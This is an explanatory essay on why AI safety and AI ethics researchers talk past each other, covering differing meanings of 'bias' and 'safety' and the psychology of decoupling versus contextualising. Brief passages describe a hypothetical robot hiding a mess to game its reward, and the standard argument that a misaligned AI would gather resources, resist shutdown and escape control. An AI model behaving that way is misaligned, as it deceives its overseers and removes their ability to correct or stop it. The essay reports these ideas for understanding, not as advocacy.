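# Why conversations about AI risk and about algorithmic bias often fail to connect: historical context and the meaning of rationality

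## Who are the two groups, and what does each mean by bias, safety and harm?

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research and advocacy that seek to restrain artificial intelligence. People in AI safety work mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as losing control of advanced AI. People in AI ethics work mainly on discrimination, labour, privacy and accountability in systems that companies and governments already use. The fields overlap, and people in them often support the same regulation. But relations have been poor for years, partly because the two groups rely on the same few words and mean different things by them.

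The tension became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit the damage AI does to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms that the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) start from this exchange and ask how far there really are two sides.

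### Where AI safety came from

Bristow and colleagues trace the technical worry to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. The present community formed online. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of enthusiasts who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. (Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety.) The list's members included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was writing about how to design a benevolent one, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

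Three names come up constantly in accounts of what followed.

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog. Its members try to reason more clearly and to catch their own errors of judgment. They were seriously discussing human-level AI in the 2010s, when few others were.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. It began among Oxford philosophers and first concentrated on helping people in extreme poverty, which remains a core cause. Its leading figures gradually gave more weight to threats to humanity, and by 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing of these. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, made AI risk an official area for grants in 2016. According to Justen, it has since spent more than $530 million on the cause, most of it from the Facebook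 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Longtermists usually start from the premise that a person's interests count equally whenever that person lives. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, they give great weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who aren't longtermists can also fear such an event, because it would kill people alive today or ruin their lives.

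The field entered mainstream computer science with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. The paper described the problem in ordinary engineering terms. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded only speed, or might cover up a mess because they rewarded it for seeing none. AI safety researchers now work at companies such as Anthropic, at nonprofits and in government institutes, and publish at machine-learning conferences and on LessWrong.

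They disagree considerably among themselves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, are among the most alarmed. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Others think a cautious company at the frontier can develop the needed safeguards and set standards for its rivals, and the two sides argue publicly over whether Anthropic is that company or a hypocrite. Many of them nevertheless expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, surpass the most capable humans soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly, as Williams (2026) summarises their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

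### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics emerged in the mid-2010s from research on fairness in universities and technology companies. Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the study of how society and technology shape each other. Civil-rights advocates brought longer experience of discrimination in lending, hiring and policing. Justen credits much of the early energy to 2016 research on racial bias in facial recognition and in tools that inform prison sentencing.

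The best-known study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), came two years later. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and compared their errors by gender and skin tone. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this gap. Much of the field still measures a system's performance separately for each group and asks whom its mistakes affect.

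The main conference for research on algorithmic bias is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and the field's research centres include the AI Now Institute. Timnit Gebru worked at Google until her disputed dismissal in 2020. She and Margaret Mitchell helped create model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that drew on the field's work.

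Views within AI ethics vary. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, uses the history of the idea to argue that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Someone who accepts this will find it hard even to state a forecast of superintelligence. But a researcher can measure how a hiring program affects women without taking a view on whether the phrase is coherent.

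### Three meanings of "bias"

A cognitive bias is a way that human judgment systematically departs from a standard of good reasoning. For example, someone might think flying is more dangerous than driving because plane crashes come to mind easily. This is the most common sense of "bias" on LessWrong.

Statistical bias is a property of an estimation method. If θ is the true value of a quantity and θ̂ is the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average error over many repetitions. A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy on average has a bias of two kilograms, even if nobody is treated unfairly as a result.

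Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that an automated system imposes on a social group. Bristow and colleagues wrote their glossary to help the two camps understand each other. They define "bias" in a similar way, as patterns that disproportionately favour or disfavour particular people or groups. A newcomer would not learn from their entry that the word has other uses.

Reducing algorithmic bias can increase statistical bias, and vice versa. Suppose a firm trains a program to predict the ratings that managers will give to new employees, and the managers rate women half a point lower than men for the same work. A program with no statistical bias predicts those ratings correctly on average, so it also scores women half a point lower. If the firm adds half a point to every woman's score, the program stops passing on the managers' prejudice but becomes a biased predictor of their ratings.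 An engineer and a critic could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the original program was "biased".

Confusing cognitive bias with algorithmic bias does more damage to arguments about AI risk. A rationalist and a fairness researcher may both agree that "we need to get bias out of decisions about AI." The rationalist is likely to mean errors in reasoning, such as being moved more by vivid stories than by large numbers, and so wants to set individual cases aside and compare the sizes of the risks. The fairness researcher is likely to mean discrimination, such as neglecting the people whom AI systems have already hurt, and so wants their cases considered. If the rationalist then suggests giving less weight to the story of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match, the fairness researcher hears a proposal to remove bias by discarding evidence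 of it, while the rationalist thinks the fairness researcher is recommending the mistake they had both just agreed to avoid.

### "Safety", "alignment" and "harm"

The meaning of "AI safety" has changed more than once. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute recalls that people worried about extinction took up the phrase around 2015 to make their concern respectable by associating it with everyday problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked so well that the phrase became ambiguous, and others promoted the narrower term "AI existential safety" to restore the distinction. A fellow director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. More recently, the common meaning of "AI safety" has shifted back towards extinction risk, though the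 phrase still covers a wider set of concerns.

In AI ethics, a program that leads police to the wrong person is a safety problem for that person. Gage writes in *AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI in the United States, that "safety" means extinction risk to one group, and bias and discrimination to another. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares the phrase "AI safety" to "election integrity" because everybody claims to support it.

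"Alignment" originally meant keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its makers or humanity. It now often means, more loosely, getting an AI system to do what people want. Bristow and colleagues report two complaints about the term from the ethics side. The first is that it can be a euphemism, since "misaligned" is a mild word for a program that wrongly denies somebody a job or a loan. The second is that it leaves open whose wishes count and whether wishes are the right target. People who have long been deprived may learn to ask for little, so a system could satisfy their stated preferences without improving their situation.

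The two groups differ more in what they count as harm than in how they define it. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in AI safety, with concern for the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations. In AI ethics they find egalitarian and prioritarian values, which direct attention to the people who already bear the heaviest burdens. A safety researcher can therefore speak of the harm in an event that may never happen, weighting its size by its probability. An ethics researcher usually means an injury to particular people, often one already documented. The groups also differ over the word "existential", which some in AI ethics use for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

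### The stereotypes and the labels

Bristow and colleagues set out the popular picture of each camp in order to take it apart. Their two caricatures run roughly as follows.

| | AI ethics, in the stereotype | AI safety, in the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Inequality, discrimination, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage | Human extinction through a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
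| Root of the problem | Social: technology reflects and amplifies prejudice | Technical: human aims are very hard to specify in code |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Role of developers | They have great control over the results and should answer for them | They have some control, but competition and geopolitics limit it |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Takes its motivation from both |

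The usual labels cause offence as well as confusion. "Near-term" is inaccurate for discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study it sound short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters those who adopt it and is probably wrong too, since AI that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade. The former institute director, speaking from within AI safety, also objects that the label assumed the danger was far off. "Ethics" is misleading because longtermism and effective altruism are also positions in moral philosophy. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that discrimination in law enforcement is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

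Bristow and colleagues argue that the two-camp picture is false. People disagree about many things besides extinction, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether freely downloadable models pose a significant risk, and whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic. Their answers do not divide them cleanly into two groups. Security specialists, open-source developers and people in poorer countries have concerns that neither stereotype captures. Both the political left and the political right include people who believe in uncontrollable AI and people who doubt it. The supposed opponents also share many views, including that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously. Bristow and colleagues rely on examples and other people's descriptions of the field rather than a survey, so they show that there are many exceptions but not how many.

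The shorthand survives because it reflects some real differences. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas themselves write, in a published summary, of "two overlapping communities". They call one disagreement arguably fundamental: most people in AI safety think developers will eventually be able to build agents beyond all human control, while most people in AI ethics think this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The groups also come from different disciplines and have often had little contact, so their literatures have developed largely separately. Justen adds that each has its own funders, gatherings and ways of earning status, though beliefs within each vary widely. The labels are probably a better guide to what someone has read and where they publish than to what they think.

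### The map in late 2026

The division into two camps never fully described the politics of AI, and it describes less of it now than it did in 2023. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in the United States. Two are AI Safety and AI Ethics. A third, the Tech Right, consists of investors and executives who expect abundance from AI and want a single federal law to override state regulation. It absorbed much of "effective accelerationism", an online movement of 2022 that treated catastrophic risk as fantasy. The MAGA Populists, from Donald Trump's political base, distrust large technology companies and fear for jobs, children and religious life. The AI Populists, mostly on the left, care more about who controls AI than about what it is. The Pragmatists concentrate on the wording of bills.

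These factions differ widely in campaign spending. By Gage's count, political action committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections, with $27.9 million from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from AI Safety and the AI Populists combined. AI Ethics spent nothing, though Gage judges that it had influence. The tracker that supplied the figures labels both AI Safety and the AI Populists "pro-safety", which gives "safety" yet another meaning, because the populists mainly object to the industry's wealth and power.

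Some alliances have also formed that the old stereotypes would not predict. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same event in Washington. Both warned of potentially catastrophic risks and of the power that AI companies have amassed (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was also on the programme, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus is looking for common ground with libertarians on the right over surveillance, long a concern of AI ethics (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

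Some researchers reject the choice between the camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and, separately, how seriously they take the human and institutional obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives fall into the same group as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. The three researchers take both the power and the obstacles very seriously. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI could be as transformative as electricity without being like a separate species.

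The older quarrel has moved into party politics. Many on the American left dismiss warnings of catastrophe as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips argues that the hype and the danger are both real. Phillips wants the left to use union power and state regulation against the danger instead of treating the people who warn of it as opponents.

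## Why do some people think that reasoning well means setting context aside?

Someone who dismisses a warning about AI because it helps AI companies sell their products is judging the warning partly by its uses. Many people in the rationalist community think we should first ask whether the warning is true, and only then who gains from it. Judging a claim apart from its associations, speaker, history and likely uses is called decoupling. Contextualising means treating these as part of what must be judged. Decoupling has serious critics, but the case for it is strong and starts with experiments on how people reason.

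### The roses problem

*The Fundamental Computational Biases of Human Cognition* (Stanovich, 2003) begins with a short argument: "All living things need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are living things." The reader has to say whether it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

About 70% of the university students who have tried this problem wrongly call the argument valid. The premises are that all living things need water and that roses need water. They allow nonliving things to need water too, so they don't imply that roses are living things.

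The mistake is much easier to see in another argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. According to Stanovich, the students miss it in the argument about roses because they already know that roses are alive. The conclusion seems right, so they don't check whether it follows from the premises.

The error matters even though roses really are alive, because a person who accepts bad arguments for true conclusions will also accept bad arguments for false conclusions that sound right. Suppose that all fraudulent companies praise their own products, and a certain company praises its own products. Somebody who already dislikes the company may feel that this proves it is fraudulent.

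Stanovich attributes such errors to a few deep habits, which he calls "fundamental computational biases". People bring what they already know about a subject to a problem, even when the problem is purely formal. They look for social cues where there are none, see design in chance events, and think in stories more easily than in abstractions. These habits usually help, but they cause errors when a task requires someone to ignore something, as when a judge tells jurors to disregard a remark they have just heard, or a teacher marks an essay by a pupil with a bad reputation.

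### Who gets these problems right?

A wrong answer to one puzzle might be only a lapse of attention, so Stanovich and his colleague Richard West gave students many different reasoning tasks and checked whether the same people did well on all of them.

One task was a card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7. Another task asked students to choose a car using either a large survey of owners or one friend's heartfelt story. A third asked them to rate the quality of arguments, which they could do well only by setting aside their own opinions on the subject.

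If the mistakes were random lapses, scores on one task would not predict scores on another. In fact the correlations among several of the tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. Scores also rose with results on the SAT, the American university entrance test:

| Task | Correlation with SAT, first experiment (about 180 students) | Correlation with SAT, second experiment (about 530 students) |
|---|---|---|
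| Syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Card puzzle | 0.39 | not included |
| Statistics against a vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Rating arguments apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Judging whether two things vary together | not included | 0.24 |
| Not judging a decision by its luck | not included | 0.17 |
| All tasks in the second experiment combined | not applicable | 0.55 |

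Performance on syllogisms correlated most strongly with ability. In these tasks, students have to set aside what they know about the world to follow the form of the argument. Stanovich and West concluded that limits on mental capacity matter especially for tasks that require people to strip away content. Other biases seem to have little to do with intelligence. Overconfidence and the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions were both almost unrelated to ability.

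A correlation of 0.55 means that SAT scores account for about 30% of the variation in the combined score, so other influences could also matter a good deal. For each problem, some of the students who solved it had modest ability by the standards of their university. But university students vary less in ability than the general public, which probably lowers the correlations.

Some critics say that the textbook answer is the wrong standard, and that psychologists have used it to mark sensible people wrong. Stanovich and West reply with an idea from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky: if people move towards an answer as they come to understand the problem better, that is some evidence for the answer. A standard can fail this test. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky explained to people the arguments for and against a rule of decision theory, the rule that they should ignore any circumstance in which all their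 options lead to the same result. People found the case against the rule at least as convincing as the case for it, and did not generally change their choices to follow it. The textbook answer to the roses problem does better on this test, because hardly anybody who has understood the mice example goes on defending the roses argument.

The SAT correlations are weaker support for the standard than they may appear. An entrance test also rewards students for answering the question as set, without asking who wrote it or whether the premises are true. Perhaps people who do well on both kinds of test learned to do this at school.

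### What Luria's villagers declined to do

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people who had never had that lesson. He travelled to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was forcing peasants into collective farms and teaching many adults to read. He told villagers that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked them what colour the bears in Novaya Zemlya are.

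Many villagers who had never been to school would not answer the question. One man said he had seen a black bear and never any other kind, and that his people spoke only of what they had seen. Another said only someone who had been there could answer. People with even a little schooling generally had no trouble with the question.

The interviews are good evidence that answering from the premises alone is a convention people usually learn at school, but they do little to show that the villagers couldn't reason. The man who wanted an eyewitness reasoned well: only those who had been there could say, he had not been there, so he couldn't say. He just wouldn't replace his own premises with a stranger's. He may also have been wise to be careful about what he told educated outsiders during collectivisation. Schooling wasn't the only difference between the villagers, either, since many of those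 who had it were young people active in running the new farms.

Later research suggests that the barrier is fairly low. In 2005 Maria Dias and colleagues reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the problem was set on a distant planet. The setting apparently made it clear that they were meant to reason from the premises as given. This is encouraging for defenders of decoupling, because it suggests that most people can do it once they see the point of the exercise.

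### How a term about make-believe came to describe a way of arguing

The word "decoupling" comes from research on pretending. *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones*, a post on Lucy Keer's blog Drossbucket, traces it to a 1987 paper by the psychologist Alan Leslie about how a toddler can treat a banana as a telephone. Leslie proposed that the child's mind forms a representation of the banana, then copies it. The child can turn the copy into a telephone without changing the original. Because the two are "decoupled", the child can talk into a banana without coming to believe that bananas are telephones.

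Stanovich and Maggie Toplak applied this to adult thought in 2013. To work out what would happen if something were true, a person has to build a temporary model of the world and keep it apart from beliefs about the real one. They made this ability, and the effort of sustaining it, the defining feature of slow, deliberate thinking. Keer points out that if toddlers can decouple, decoupling can't be what separates rational adults from irrational ones. Perhaps adults differ mainly in how long they can keep the model separate while working through a complicated problem.

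Decoupling in this technical sense does not require people to ignore a speaker's motives or the history of an idea. Stanovich has continued to use the term in much the same way. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, decoupling lets people form goals beyond their current ones.

The meaning of "decoupling" began to widen when Sarah Constantin, a blogger in the rationalist community, summarised Stanovich's research. Constantin described decoupling as an ability to block out context and experience and "just follow formal rules", and speculated that there might be a "cognitive decoupling elite" of people who are especially good at it. Keer, who blogs as Drossbucket, took up the phrase in *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) and discussed what decoupling feels like. Keer has a doctorate in physics and worked as a programmer, but finds step-by-step abstract reasoning unpleasant.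 Keer compares this to a passage in Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*, whose narrator loves the leaf shapes and bread mould of botany but loathes physics for shrinking everything into letters and numbers. The narrator still gets an A in physics, so someone can dislike decoupling and be good at it.

John Nerst, who writes about why people disagree, commented on the post the day it appeared, saying that both kinds of thinking have their place. Soon afterwards he published the analysis that made the idea popular, in which he turned decoupling into a rule of debate. Nerst argued that scientists have to isolate ideas because they work by isolating variables. Among people with this training, saying "by X I don't mean Y" is enough to detach a claim from its usual implications, and others are supposed to judge the claim alone. Nerst called this a magical ritual. Novelists, journalists and politicians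 depend on what words suggest, so they don't expect a disclaimer to remove those suggestions.

*A high decoupling failure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "decoupling" can refer to a cultural norm, a cognitive skill or a personal disposition. The experiments mainly test the skill. They show that some people find it easier than others to set knowledge aside when a task calls for it, but they don't show when a conversation calls for doing so. For example, a novelist might be excellent at syllogisms and still think that a politician's disclaimer is worthless.

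### What Sam Harris and Ezra Klein thought they were arguing about

Nerst's example was a bitter dispute about race and IQ. In April 2017 the author and podcaster Sam Harris interviewed Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. The book discusses differences in average IQ scores between racial groups and suggests that genes are probably part of the cause. Protesters had recently disrupted a talk by Murray at Middlebury College, and Harris wanted to defend him.

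The psychologists Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett replied in Vox, the news site Ezra Klein then edited, with *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ* (2017). They accepted that IQ tests measure something real and opposed silencing Murray. But they rejected his account of group differences in IQ and thought Harris hadn't challenged him enough.

Harris and Klein then argued by email, and Harris published the exchange in March 2018 (Harris (2018), in *Ezra Klein*). In it, Klein suggested that they were talking about two different questions: whether Murray had the science right, and whether Vox had joined in a campaign of defamation. Klein thought the first was still open and wanted Harris to discuss it with an expert. Harris thought the relevant science was uncontroversial and wanted to talk about the second, so he proposed "a conversation about public conversation".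 He saw the Vox article as part of a moral panic that was destroying the reputations of people who discussed data honestly.

Harris and Klein also disagreed about what the evidence supports. Harris said it would be surprising if two populations had exactly the same average for any heritable trait. Klein answered that Black and white Americans live in conditions far too unequal for the evidence to support conclusions as strong as Murray's. He wrote that Black families earning $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods with incomes similar to those where white families earning $30,000 live.

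In public Klein put more weight on history. "You cannot discuss this topic without discussing its toxic past", he wrote in an essay that appears in Bunk's *Sam Harris, Charles Murray, and the Allure of Race Science*. He meant that centuries of violence and discrimination had affected the test scores, and that people had long used claims about inferior ability to justify the discrimination. On this view, the history is part of the evidence as well as a reason for tact.

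Klein and Harris finally recorded a podcast together in April 2018. Butterflies and Wheels' *A truly rational conversation not contaminated by identity politics* quotes Klein reminding Harris of his introduction of a Black guest, the economist Glenn Loury. Harris had said he wanted someone he could trust to have a rational conversation free of identity politics. Klein said that Harris treated identity politics as disqualifying other people from reasoning well, and didn't notice that he practised it too.

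Quillette (2018) described how much Harris and Klein agreed on. Neither would commit himself on whether genes play a part in the racial gap. Both thought Murray should be free to speak, and neither endorsed his social policies. According to Nerst, they disagreed about whether the subject belonged to science or to politics. Harris wanted to treat Murray's claims as ordinary scientific hypotheses, while Klein saw them also as moves in a long political struggle. Nerst thought each man's approach looked like a fault to the other: decouplers seem to lack empathy for the people a claim threatens, and contextualisers seem biased and unable to think straight.

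This explains much of the bad temper, but the emails only partly fit it. In 2017, Klein kept trying to return to the scientific dispute, while Harris wanted to discuss the moral atmosphere around it. Harris also attributed the conclusions of Richard Nisbett, one of the three psychologists, to Nisbett's ideological commitments, which is a way of judging a claim by its source. Both men used context but disagreed about which parts of it mattered.

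### Two norms, and a tweet about eugenics

Later in 2018, Chris Leong restated Nerst's idea on LessWrong as two sets of expectations about conversation. Under decoupling norms, a speaker may reasonably ask others to consider a claim in isolation, and someone who keeps bringing up its implications seems to be thinking sloppily or dodging the point. Under contextualising norms, listeners may reasonably expect a speaker to address certain implications, and a speaker who won't seems careless or evasive.

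Leong imagines that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the rate of everyone else. A decoupler thinks anyone should be able to say so plainly. A contextualiser worries that people will start to fear those with blue eyes, and expects the speaker at least to add that they should not be stereotyped as criminals. The two can still agree on the numbers. If the rate were two in 100,000 for blue-eyed people and one in 100,000 for everyone else, both could accept that 99,998 of every 100,000 blue-eyed people are not murderers. The contextualiser worries that listeners will remember only that the rate is double.

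Leong doesn't say that either norm is always right. People can use true statements to ruin a group's reputation, and ignoring that when it happens would be naive. But people can also dismiss almost any claim by saying it serves somebody's agenda. Leong therefore wants decoupling to be the rule in at least some places.

In philosophy seminars, people can discuss an argument without being taken to endorse its conclusion. *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (Brown, 2022) gives the example of a survival lottery, in which doctors kill healthy people at random and use their organs to save a larger number of others. A philosopher can say that the lottery might lengthen the average life without wanting anyone to set it up. Brown argues that if listeners refused to separate saying this from endorsing the lottery, people would risk being denounced for exploring arguments whose conclusions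 they reject. Separating the two also protects people who want to find out why a repugnant argument fails.

The convention works less well among strangers. In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that it is one thing to deplore eugenics on moral grounds and another to conclude that it wouldn't work. He wrote that it works for cows, horses, pigs, dogs and roses, and asked why it wouldn't work for humans. The subject was already in the news. Wester (2020) recalls in *The eugenics debate isn't over* that Andrew Sabisky, an adviser to the British government, resigned around that time over comments supporting eugenics.

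Many readers took Dawkins to be defending eugenics. In further tweets, quoted by BioEdge, he explained that he deplored eugenic policies and was attacking a bad inference, from "X would be bad" to "So X is impossible". He meant only that selective breeding could make people run faster or jump higher. The logical mistake is similar to the one in the roses problem. People who like a conclusion, in this case that eugenics could never work, may not notice that the argument for it is invalid.

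The journalist Tom Chivers used Nerst's distinction to explain the uproar. In his view, Dawkins thought he had set context aside by separating the moral question from the practical one, but many readers could not hear "eugenics" and "work" together without thinking of the word's history, from Francis Galton, who coined it, to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. Coyne (2020), in *Tom Chivers has a theory about the latest Dawkins kerfuffle*, quotes Chivers at length but is not persuaded. Coyne, a biologist, agreed with Dawkins on the logic and thought the critics had mostly misread him on purpose. He added that many of them were scientists, who on Chivers's account should have found decoupling easy. Neither Chivers nor Coyne had evidence about how the critics reasoned. Still, some scientists refused to decouple here, which counts against sorting people into fixed types. It fits Leong's account better,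 since a person can follow one norm at work and another on Twitter.

### Why this matters for arguments about AI risk

Arguments about AI risk depend heavily on decoupling. In a common version, the listener supposes that AI systems will come to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and that developers still won't know how to give them exactly the goals they intend. A system with the wrong goals would probably have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If it were also much more capable than its makers, they might be unable to stop it. Each step may sound plausible, but the conclusion, that everybody might die, sounds like fiction.

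People who have learned to decouple try not to base their judgment on the film. They take the premises one at a time, ask whether each is true and whether the conclusion follows, and insist that critics say which step is wrong. Whereas students accept an invalid argument in the roses problem because they believe its conclusion, people here are tempted to reject a valid argument because its conclusion seems absurd or its proponents seem strange.

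This doesn't oblige anyone to believe the conclusion. If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least as probable as its premises all being true. Someone who is confident that the conclusion is false can therefore infer that there is probably a false premise, and look for it. Someone who thinks each premise is likely may still doubt that they are all true, because the probability of that is P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂), and so on. With five premises, the product is about 59% if each term is 90%, and about 33% if each is 80%. Those figures are still alarming if the outcome is human extinction, which is why many people in AI safety think that an argument they only half believe deserves a great deal of attention.

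Some critics refuse to accept the first supposition, and Bender's objection to the phrase "artificial intelligence" is one reason to do so. This refusal is not necessarily a failure of reasoning, just as it was not for the villager who wouldn't discuss bears he had never seen. But people who reason only from experience cannot prepare for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Nobody has yet seen a machine escape human control for good, and if one did, the result might be irreversible.

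Researchers on algorithmic bias rarely have to ask people to suppose so much, because they can often test a system that is already on sale, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

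## When is it rational to let context count?

Even a test of a system already on sale needs some context. If a company announces that its facial-recognition program is 99% accurate, a listener may reasonably ask whose faces the company used, who paid for the test and why it reported only one figure. There are four separate arguments for letting such questions count. Context can help people understand what a speaker means, decide how far to trust a source, and choose a way of thinking that suits the situation. Some philosophers also think it affects how much evidence a belief needs, because some mistaken beliefs wrong the people they are about.

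### What listeners work out for themselves

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people regularly mean more than they say. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be helpful, and so will stay on topic and give about as much information as is needed. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left, because a helpful speaker who had eaten them all would have said so. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature.

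The implicature can depend on who is speaking. Brown imagines someone saying that it is perfectly acceptable for women to stay at home rather than take paid work. The remark sounds like a defence of keeping women at home if the speaker is a member of the Taliban, but like a defence of women's freedom to choose if the speaker is a lifelong campaigner for women's rights.

This may explain some of the offence people take at warnings about AI. A researcher who talks for an hour about extinction and never mentions discrimination hasn't said that discrimination is unimportant, but some listeners will infer it.

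### The Linda problem

Psychologists disagree about whether Grice's theory also explains one of the best-known reasoning errors in psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

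In the mathematical sense of "probable", Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how closely each description resembled Linda and mistaking that for its probability.

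They also considered whether the students had misunderstood. Perhaps "Linda is a bank teller", next to the other option, seemed to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. So they tried versions that should have made this reading less likely or the right answer easier to see:

| Version of the problem | Participants | Share who preferred "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
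| Rate the probability of each statement | 119 students | 82% |
| The plain option says "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each statement, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Practising doctors made the same mistake about patients. On average, 91% ranked having both a typical symptom and an unusual one as more probable than having the unusual one. Of the 62 doctors Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

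*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) offered a Gricean defence of the students. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, nobody needs to read the description of Linda to answer. People who assume that the experimenter included it for a reason will therefore look for another meaning, such as "plausible". When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word to someone who didn't know it, only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

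In another study, they gave the description a different purpose by having some students rate how typical Linda was of each group before ranking the probabilities. This reduced the error rate from 88% to 59%, or from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. Asking "how many" had an even larger effect. When students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 made the error in one study, and three of 23 did in another. But when the researchers described the same 200 women and asked for the "probability" that one of them was a bank teller, 16 of 24 students made the error.

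The bet is a problem for this defence. It doesn't use the word "probable", and a feminist bank teller would also win the bet on "bank teller", yet more than half of the students chose the worse bet. Hertwig and Kahneman eventually agreed on a joint test, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported that asking for numbers of people did not eliminate the error by itself, but that the error disappeared when they also removed the unrelated statements from the list and used clearer wording that Hertwig had proposed. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguous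 wording caused it.

Some of the original students were probably answering a different question, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all the errors. A person can also fail a task while thinking sensibly. Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, argues that a task's instructions determine what counts as solving it, whatever the context. By that standard, a student who took "probable" to mean "plausible" has not solved the mathematical problem, but may have made a reasonable guess about what the experimenter wanted.

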